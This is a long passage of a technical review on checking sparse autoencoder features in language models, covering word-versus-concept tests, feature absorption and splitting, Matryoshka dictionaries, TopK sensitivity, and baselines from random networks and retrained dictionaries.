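But the argument, which the researchers present as motivation for their experiments, relies on a very simplified model. The model assumes the directions are at right angles and the content varies randomly and evenly across them. Real reasoning probably has more structure. Steps such as subtracting a number or checking a result recur across many texts, and a dictionary could learn a feature for each. The theory also leaves out how training shapes the dictionary. The researchers didn't compare dictionaries of different sparsity at the same layer, so their experiments don't test whether sparsity is the cause.

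### When word and concept go together

The main counter-argument is that words and concepts are often connected in the model as well as in the text. The words "First, I need to" are good evidence that a plan will follow. If the model infers a plan from those words, a feature for planning should fire when someone inserts them into a passage about something else. The researchers accept that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed.

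Their definition of a genuine reasoning feature is strict, as they acknowledge. The feature has to fire reliably on reasoning, stay much less active on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and remain stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic. Many useful features would fail a similar test. The "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found works well on English text but fails the paraphrase requirement because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

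This objection partly holds against the broadest reading of the results. The feature for "First, I need to" fires equally on sentences about wiping a table and about arithmetic, but both announce a plan. The result therefore rules out the label "mathematical reasoning" but not "announcing a plan". Paraphrases that announce a plan without using the phrase are a better test of the second label, and Gemini reported that the feature depends on the exact phrase.

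One way to test the objection is to put context that excludes the concept before the word. If the model infers the concept from the word, this context should weaken the response. For example, a feature for financial institutions might fire on an isolated "bank" but should stop firing when the sentence has already mentioned a boat and a jetty, while a pure word detector will keep firing.

The other test uses a linear probe trained to detect the concept on texts that don't contain the word. The analyst then inserts the word into unrelated texts. If the probe's score rises along with the feature's activation, the model may be linking the word to the concept. If only the feature responds, it is more likely to be a word detector.

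Even if the objection holds for some features, it doesn't justify the original label. A feature that fires because the model expects reasoning is still poor evidence that any reasoning is taking place. But the failure of individual features doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of reasoning. The researchers point out that this information could be spread over many features, take a nonlinear form, or share a feature with the cue.

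### A test with four cells

The insertion and paraphrase experiments are both parts of a design that separates the word from the concept using four cells: the word with the concept, the word without it, the concept without the word, and neither. The four matched sets of sentences proposed earlier for "bank" fit this design. The table gives invented firing rates for five features labeled "financial institutions", on 100 sentences per cell.

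| Feature | Word and concept ("bank", money) | Word only ("bank", river) | Concept only ("branch", money) | Neither ("jetty", river) | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 96% | 94% | 3% | 1% | The word "bank" |
| F2 | 92% | 6% | 88% | 2% | Financial institutions |
| F3 | 90% | 8% | 5% | 1% | "Bank" in its financial sense |
| F4 | 95% | 60% | 55% | 2% | Either the word or the concept |
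| F5 | 90% | 88% | 91% | 87% | Something all the sentences share |

Comparing texts about banks with unrelated texts uses only the first and last cells. The difference between them is 95 percentage points for F1, 90 for F2, 89 for F3 and 93 for F4, so this comparison cannot distinguish the four features. The two middle cells can. They show that the original label fits only F2. F1 is a word feature, which is fine if the analyst is looking for one.

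Averages over the cells can hide the difference between F3 and F4. The average effect of the word is the rise in firing rate when the word is present, averaged over sentences with and without the concept. It is 46 points for F3 and 49 for F4. The average effect of the concept, calculated the same way, is 43 and 44 points. Yet F3 needs both the word and the concept, while F4 often fires on either alone. A single number captures this:

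interaction = both − word only − concept only + neither

It is 78 points for F3 and −18 for F4. A large positive value means the feature needs the combination, and a negative value means either one is often enough.

Activation strength matters as well as firing rate. If F1's average activation were 30 in the money sentences and 4 in the river sentences, it would clearly be sensitive to the sense despite firing almost equally often on both. With 100 independent sentences per cell, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so the gap between F4's 60% and 55% could be due to chance.

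The result depends on the quality of the sentences. The word-only cell should mostly contain natural uses of the word, since inserted words can make a passage incoherent. The concept-only cell again needs several substitutes, because a feature might respond to both "bank" and "branch" without representing what they have in common. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should check that each sentence belongs in its cell. This check matters most for a loose concept such as reasoning, because the debatable texts in the study show how easily a text can be put in the wrong cell.

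A concept that spans a whole passage may have no single position at which to read a feature's activation. The analyst can then compare each feature's peak activation across passages of equal length, as the reasoning study did.

### Automatic search for triggering texts

The four-cell test works only if the analyst suspects the right word. Someone who assumes that feature 1430 detects geometric terms is unlikely to test "both". An automatic search for text that activates the feature doesn't start from a label, so it can find words that nobody thought of.

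*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such searches on 205 features from the middle and later layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its methods build on Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which starts with a text and uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would most increase the feature's activation. EPO tries the most promising replacements and keeps those that best combine high activation with natural wording. It measures naturalness by how well a language model predicts the text.

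A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck on an awkward text that no single replacement improves, so Graham and colleagues added two variants. In one, GPT-4o periodically proposes new texts based on the best ones so far. In the other, the search keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, plus some random ones, and a second language model rewrites the rest of the text around them.

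For about 95% of features or more, all three versions found texts that activated the feature more strongly than its top corpus examples did. GPT-4o on its own managed this for only 17%, even though it had the corpus examples and Neuronpedia's description. It did worse partly because it didn't have the gradients, but in some cases the description was also misleading. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description didn't make this clear. GPT-4o followed the description and got weak activations, while the search found the number. Another feature responded more strongly to famous people from the past, although its top examples suggested that it detected recent celebrities.

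A search that raises a feature's activation just by inserting a trigger word is useful here, though this would be a flaw for most purposes. A feature that responds strongly to an out-of-place word is probably not detecting the concept. Graham and colleagues make the same point, and they inspected the results by hand to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless ones.

Like top-activating examples, the texts show what activates a feature most, which may be far from what activates it in ordinary use. The limit on unnatural wording is also loose. It allows a cross-entropy of up to 9, which in natural logarithms is a typical probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token. A search can also combine several weak triggers into one text with a high activation. The analyst should therefore use the results to choose words for the four-cell test, then measure their effects in ordinary sentences. Running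 the search again with those words banned could help fill the concept-only cell.

### Revising the label

Counterexamples are most useful when they lead to a better label. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. To address this, they test explanations against negative sentences that closely resemble the positive ones, write each explanation as separate components, and refine it through a branching series of revisions. They report that the components and revisions improve explanations, and that the closer negatives expose biases in existing methods.

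For the label "financial institutions", a close negative would be "They tied the boat up at the bank", which contains the word "bank" but doesn't refer to a financial institution. An explanation with separate components suits a feature such as F4, which would need one component for the word and another for the concept. A single phrase would have to leave one of them out or be vague enough to cover both.

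If a feature fires in the word-only cell of the four-cell test, its label needs to mention the word. If it does not fire in the concept-only cell, the label needs to name a narrower concept or require particular wording. If the analyst changes "financial institutions" to "the word 'bank'" after seeing F1's results, the new label has been fitted to those sentences and needs testing on new ones. The new sentences should include "bank" as a verb and in names such as "West Bank", since the money and river sentences cover neither use.

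## Features that stay silent when they should fire

An analyst who expects a feature for financial institutions on "bank" but doesn't find one in the ranked list may conclude that the model does not represent the idea there. How reliable that conclusion is depends on the feature's sensitivity. The table gives the probability that the concept is present given that the feature did not fire, assuming that the concept was initially equally likely to be present or absent and that the feature never fires when the concept is absent.

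| Sensitivity of the feature | Probability that the concept is present anyway |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 44% |

At a sensitivity of 0.2, the missing feature has barely changed the odds.

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. Even if it has one, that feature can fail to fire for at least three reasons. A more specific feature can fire in its place on certain words. The original feature may respond to only some of the texts that resemble its examples, often for no known reason. In a TopK dictionary, it can also have a positive score but be set to zero because enough other features score higher.

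### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named the first of these problems in *A is for Absorption*. They studied spelling because the right answer is known for every word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They read the residual stream at "dog", trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

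In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most such tokens, but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a probe correctly classifies it as starting with S. Feature 1085 fires instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word.

Feature 1085 also carries the spelling information. Its decoder column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the residual stream as feature 6510 does. To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues ablated each feature and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. According to the survey *Feature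 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085. As the survey notes, this is evidence about one feature in one dictionary.

Training produces this arrangement because of the sparsity penalty. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, where w₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ is the direction for "short". The activation vector is w₁ + w₂ on "short" and w₁ on other S-words. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both activation vectors perfectly.

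| | General feature's column | Word feature's column | Activations on "short" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | w₁ | w₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | w₁ | w₁ + w₂ | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The absorbed version has the lower penalty, and training can reach it gradually. If the word feature's column is w₂ + δw₁, the general feature needs an activation of only 1 − δ on "short". The two activations then sum to 2 − δ, so every small increase in δ lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. If all columns are fixed at length one, full absorption raises the word feature's activation to √2, but the sum still falls from 2 to about 1.41. In a TopK dictionary, absorption frees a place for another feature.

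Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, a small dictionary recovered all four. They then made one concept, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside another, present 25% of the time. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, while the features for the two unrelated concepts stayed correct.

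They also measured how often absorption occurs in real dictionaries. They counted a case when every feature for a letter was silent on a token that the probe classified correctly, and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified tokens that meet these conditions. Every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption, and wider and sparser dictionaries showed more.

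The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed role or the general feature fires weakly. The measurement also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating features at the word has little effect. Spelling is an unusual property, so the rates may not carry over to concepts such as financial institutions. The mechanism could still apply to them, since it requires only that a more general concept is always present when a specific one is.

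### Splitting

Absorption leaves a general feature that fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover, while splitting divides the concept among several narrower features and may leave no general one. Chanin and colleagues found a split in a layer 0 dictionary, where feature 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L".

Splits are detected by training a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, that feature counts as part of the split. Adding a second feature improved the score noticeably for "L" but made little difference for "N".

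Splitting is usually easier to handle than absorption. Someone who looks for features related to the letter L will find both halves, and may prefer to have them separate. But splitting still affects a token's list. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. The list for a comma then has no general punctuation feature, although the comma feature's decoder column includes the punctuation direction. The analyst can recover the general concept by looking for what the narrow features have in common.

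### What Matryoshka dictionaries changed

A Matryoshka SAE is one dictionary trained as several nested dictionaries of increasing size. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its training objective adds up the errors from five reconstructions of each activation vector, which use only the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all 65,536.

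This discourages absorption because the small dictionaries must reconstruct activations without most of the specific features. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not, silencing the general feature on "short" would worsen the smallest dictionary's reconstruction, so training favors keeping it active.

The next table compares this design with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, with an L0 of 40 in both cases.

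| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries have slightly worse reconstruction and take about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues also found this kind of gap in a feature unrelated to spelling. One feature in a 300-feature dictionary fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names. In a 1,000-feature dictionary, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general one that still fired on "Lily".

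*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the design has its own weakness. When a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated concepts a feature each, the feature for one also picks up part of the other. The same thing happens when L0 is too low. In the paper's simplest test, a dictionary with a single feature had to represent a general concept and a specific one that accompanied it 20% of the time. Ideally, the feature's cosine similarity with the specific concept would have been zero, but it was about a quarter of its similarity with the general one.

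To look for hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 features to trained dictionaries, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder columns shifted along the directions of the new features. The shift was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but persisted at 65,536. *Feature Hedging* argues that Matryoshka dictionaries have somewhat less absorption but more hedging, because their inner levels are narrow. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run.

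### The 427 words beginning with Z

The feature that fired on all 427 z-words in Lin's test, described earlier, came from a Matryoshka dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary as a whole had an average absorption score of 0.05 and 1.12 features per letter, consistent with Bussmann and colleagues' results.

This is good evidence that the feature has few gaps on z-words, but the account reports no test on other words. A feature that fired on every English word would also have scored 427 out of 427. This matters because the feature fires fairly often; Lin had to raise the density threshold to find it. Testing 427 words that don't start with "z" would give its false-positive rate, and words such as "pizza" and "xylophone" would show whether it responds to a "z" later in a word or to the sound without the letter.

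The account doesn't report the same test on an ordinary dictionary, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the Matryoshka design. It also covers only one letter, and other letters could still have gaps despite an average absorption score of 0.05. Lin does not claim that the result solves absorption.

### Measuring sensitivity

Absorption is easiest to detect when someone knows which inputs should activate a feature. Tian and colleagues designed a test that requires neither that knowledge nor a label. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples from two million tokens of text. Ten were the strongest, and the other five were drawn at random, with higher activations more likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these examples. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

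The main experiment used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but a feature can miss most similar texts even when its label describes its firings very well. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 (2%) had at most 0.2. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

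Human ratings clearly count against the idea that most failures occurred because the generated texts were too different from the feature's activating examples. Judges compared individual texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of 24 real activating examples. Only one generated text seemed unrelated. Because the sample of real examples was so small, the true figure for them could be some 15 points higher or lower.

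The test itself may still cause some failures. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them failed because the generated passages opened with the words meant to activate the feature. About 30% of all generated texts had five or fewer tokens before those words, and features failed somewhat more often on these texts.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. All seven dictionary designs in a second collection, including Matryoshka, showed the same decline. This suggests that absorption does not fully explain the decline, although the study did not separate the causes. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity.

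These averages apply to a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in the two million tokens. They also dropped features that stopped firing on many of their examples when those examples were trimmed to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Together, the two filters removed 51% of the features examined in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on long contexts. An analyst might well expect a feature for the topic of a long article to fire on "bank", but the study probably excluded that feature.

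### The TopK cutoff

In a TopK dictionary, a feature with a positive score can also stay silent because higher-scoring features take all k places, a cause unrelated to the concept itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a change of wording causes this. They define a feature's margin on an input z as

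mᵢ(z) = aᵢ(z) − (the kth largest score among all the other features)

where aᵢ(z) is feature i's score before the cutoff. The feature fires if both its margin and its score are positive. The following invented example has four features and k = 3.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the original text | 9 | 6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Score on a paraphrase | 8.8 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

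On the original text, C has a margin of 4.1 − 4.0 = 0.1 and fires. On the paraphrase, its margin is 4.0 − 4.2 = −0.2, so D replaces it, even though C's score fell by only 0.1. Feature A has a margin of 5 on the original text, so a change this small would not displace it. In general, a feature stops firing when the paraphrase reduces its margin by more than the original margin. In a ReLU dictionary with the same scores, C would have fired on both texts.

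Huang and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using three widths and three values of k. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that each kept the meaning. They called a feature rare if it fired on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. The table averages over the three widths. Its last column gives the share of texts on which the kth and next scores differed by less than 0.01.

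| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a very close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have meant picking the setting with the least reliable rare features.

The margin also predicted which features would drop out. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by margin. On paraphrases, 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. These rates probably exaggerate the problem. Together, the groups contain almost exactly 128 features for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they appear to include features that made the top 128 with a score of zero or below and would never have counted as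 firing. The pattern was similar but less extreme in a Gemma Scope JumpReLU dictionary, where the margin is the distance to the feature's own threshold, with rates falling from 61.8% to 1.5%.

Average sensitivity fell as k rose, whereas Tian and colleagues found that a higher L0 goes with higher sensitivity. However, the two studies measured different things. The test of k used paraphrases, which replace many of the words, while Tian and colleagues used new texts modelled on a feature's examples, which often keep the words that matter. Raising k also admits features with lower scores, which would not have fired at all with k = 32. Part of the fall in average sensitivity may therefore come from counting these weak firings, and not from any feature becoming less reliable.

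Two details of the GPT-2 experiment limit what we can conclude from it about single tokens. The researchers averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in each text and encoded the average, although the dictionary had learned to reconstruct those of individual tokens. Their "rare" features are also fairly common by the standards of large dictionaries. In the main setting, about three-quarters of the live features fired too rarely to be included in any of the averages.

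The proposed repair is an extra term in training, which Huang and colleagues call pairwise rank stabilization. For each feature i that fires on a text, it adds the penalty

λ × max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B))

Here x′ is the paraphrase, B is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on that paraphrase, and γ is a small target gap of 0.01. The penalty is zero if the feature's score exceeds B by at least γ. On texts not used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and the reconstruction error barely changed. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cutoff on every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less sensitive.

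The repair is less convincing outside GPT-2. It added 1.7 points in a Qwen model but subtracted 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B. Even in GPT-2, part of the gain may come from features firing more often. In a separate comparison, the share of rare features that kept firing on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share that fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The repair also requires training a new dictionary, so it does not help anyone using a public one.

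### Checking a missing feature

The quickest check is to read the missing feature's value before the threshold or cutoff, which is the dot product of its encoder row and the activation, plus the bias. Most tools discard this number, but it takes one line of code to compute. A value just under a JumpReLU threshold, or a rank of 105 when k is 100, means the feature narrowly missed the list. A very low value rules out a near miss but not absorption, because an absorbed feature's encoder learns to give low scores on the words where it should fire.

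Paraphrases show whether a feature's silence depends on the wording. For a study of "bank", they should keep the word and change the text before it. If each paraphrase is an independent trial, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 will be silent on all ten of ten paraphrases only about once in a thousand times. With a sensitivity of 0.2, this happens 11% of the time, so the same silence is much weaker evidence when the feature is unreliable. Features low on a TopK list may also disappear after a slight rewording, so they shouldn't carry much weight in an interpretation.

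To look for absorption, the analyst needs a direction w for the missing concept, such as a difference of means computed on other words. Each firing feature j contributes fⱼ(x) (dⱼ · w) to the reconstruction along that direction. On "short", ranking the features by this number should put feature 1085 at the top, even though its cosine with the probe is small. A very active feature can contribute a lot by accident, so the analyst also needs to run the same calculation on words without the concept for comparison. Absorption also changes the general feature's weights. Its decoder column stays close to the concept's direction, but its encoder row gains a negative component along the specific feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect absorption but warn that it can have other causes.

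One can look for splitting by taking the features whose decoder columns are most similar to the silent feature's and checking which of them fire. If the punctuation feature is silent but the comma feature is active, the narrower feature is representing the concept.

The last check is to repeat the analysis with a narrower dictionary for the same layer, where absorption is usually less common, or with a Matryoshka dictionary if one exists. If "financial institutions" fires on "bank" in a 16,000-feature dictionary but not in a million-feature one, the concept is probably present and the wider dictionary has divided it differently. A very narrow dictionary is counterproductive because of hedging: a feature that mixes finance with a related concept could fire on "bank" for the wrong reason. If the feature is silent in every dictionary, a linear probe trained on other words can still test for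 the concept without relying on a dictionary.

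## Checking against chance, random networks and retrained dictionaries

A feature that fires on a token can mislead an analyst as easily as one that stays silent. The strongest feature has the highest of many thousands of scores, so its score is usually high partly by luck. A good label is not enough to make the feature trustworthy, because untrained networks also yield features with good labels. A second dictionary trained on the same activations may not contain the feature.

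### How many features pass by chance

In a dictionary of 16,384 features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens, about 82 features fire on any one token. Even a token chosen at random therefore has about 82 candidates, and a few of them could easily seem relevant to it.

Requiring a feature to fire in several contexts removes most of these coincidences. If firings in different contexts were independent, a feature with density p would fire in exactly j of ten contexts with probability C(10, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j contexts from ten. Adding these probabilities for every j that meets the requirement, then multiplying by the number of features, gives the number expected to pass by chance. The last column includes 100 additional hypothetical dense features, each firing on 20% of tokens.

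| Fires in at least | Expected among 16,384 sparse features | Expected among 100 dense features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 contexts | 801 | 89 |
| 2 of 10 | 18 | 62 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.24 | 32 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.00001 | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | Practically 0 | 0.008 |

Firing in five of ten contexts is very strong evidence against chance for a sparse feature but almost none for a dense one. The analyst should therefore compare each feature's count with the count expected by chance given its density, rather than apply one cutoff to all features.

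Real contexts are not independent, though. Ten sentences containing "bank" tend to share a topic, and if they come from a template, they also share a format and the word's position. Suppose 30 features fire on 0.5% of all tokens but on half the tokens in financial text. About 19 of these features would fire on the analyst's chosen word in at least five of ten sentences about finance, whatever the word was. The calculation above would put the probability of even one such feature at about one in 100,000.

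A better baseline is to pick another word at random from each of the ten sentences, at a similar position, and count the features that pass the same cutoff. If "bank" gives 25 features and the random words give 20 on average, most of the features on the list respond to the sentences rather than to "bank". Repeating the draw many times also shows which features keep passing on other words.

Selecting the largest difference scores can also make chance differences look like real effects. If no feature responded differently to "bank" and "branch", the largest of 16,384 differences would still be about four standard errors above zero. With 50 contexts in each set, that corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.8, which researchers usually call a large effect. This estimate assumes the differences are independent and normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation for sparse features.

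The held-out half of the default design removes this bias, because a feature selected by luck should have an average difference near zero there.

When there are too few contexts to split, the analyst can randomly swap which sentence in each matched pair counts as the "bank" sentence, repeat the whole search, and record the top score. The real top score should exceed nearly all of those from a thousand such runs. Each run must repeat every choice that depended on the data, including the choice of layer, or the baseline will be too low.

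### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

These checks test whether a feature is connected to the token, but not whether the model learned that connection in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability scores can show this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of five versions of each Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

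| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

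They sampled 100 features per dictionary and used a language model to label them and score the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

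A network with random weights can score well because it still gives each word a consistent vector. A feature that fires on one word is easy to label, even if the network has learned nothing about that word. The scores fall sharply when the control removes this consistency.

Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose a vector x = Dz combines a few active concepts z along the directions in D. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few active concepts along new directions, so a dictionary can still find them. In toy experiments, random MLPs even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains the results in transformers.

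One measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy is low if the feature responds to only one or two tokens. It rose with depth in trained models, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to a few tokens. A middle-layer feature that responds to many words with a common meaning is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "bank". High entropy alone isn't enough, since the noise control had high entropy too.

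### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary. One baseline freezes the decoder columns at random values and trains the rest. Another freezes the encoder rows at random values, so training can change when a feature fires only by adjusting the feature's threshold. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, trains the decoder columns but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

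The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept. Causal editing measures whether changing feature values alters one fact about a subject without altering the others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
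| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

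The headline figures support a narrower conclusion than they appear to, because they compare the trained dictionary with whichever baseline did best on each measure. No single baseline matched it on every measure. Over three training runs per variant, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs are too few to conclude that the trained dictionaries and baselines performed equally in the remaining comparisons.

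The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The best of 73,728 purely random columns would typically reach only about 0.09. But raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so this leeway does not explain most of the performance.

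The encoder matters more to someone studying a token, because it determines when a feature fires. The soft-frozen dictionary's encoder trains freely, so its features can learn to fire on meaningful text. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer baseline for firing patterns. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. That is far below the trained dictionary's average, but it still means that a random direction can look interpretable. An analyst choosing from tens of thousands of features will find many that do.

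Tests on artificial data show more directly that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known concepts, some far more common than others, with an average of 20 present at a time. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A feature for a rare sense of a word therefore needs more checking than one for a common topic.

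### What the baselines say about one feature

Neither study claims that trained dictionaries contain nothing real. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming dictionaries find as little in trained models as in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as criticizing evaluation methods rather than rejecting SAEs. Both studies compare averages over samples of features, and these averages can be equal even when individual features differ greatly. For example, the "board" feature that Kissane and colleagues examined passed specific tests that a random direction would be very unlikely to pass.

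A high label score is weak evidence that the model learned the concept. If 60% of features in a trained model and 50% in a random one scored above 0.8, a score above 0.8 would raise the odds that a feature came from the trained model by a factor of only 1.2.

How much a comparison with a random network matters depends on the claim. The claim that a feature fires on the word "bank" can be just as true in a random network as in a trained one. But the claim that the model has learned to group banks with other lenders is about training, so a random network is the right comparison. The analyst would have to train a new dictionary on the random network's activations, because one trained on the original model's activations would not fit them.

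SAE proponents could also argue that features are meaningful in groups, even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the probe five features instead of one. The best frozen baseline was 3% to 8% less accurate than the trained dictionary, in relative terms, so the trained dictionaries have a real but modest advantage. But this argument doesn't justify labelling features one at a time, as most analyses of a token do.

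### Retraining with another seed

Retraining the dictionary is a stronger check. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a feature reflects the activations and not the starting weights, it should reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

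Only 42% of features were shared. For dictionaries with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Many unmatched features still had good labels. One label described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.87 on detection, although the feature's cosine with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Such a feature may respond to a real pattern in the text, but an analyst who had trained the dictionary with the other seed would probably not have found it.

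Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature recurs across 96 TopK dictionaries trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average recurrence rate was about 75%, which is not directly comparable with the 42% above because the model site, width and matching rule differ. They also compared dictionary designs at similar levels of sparsity.

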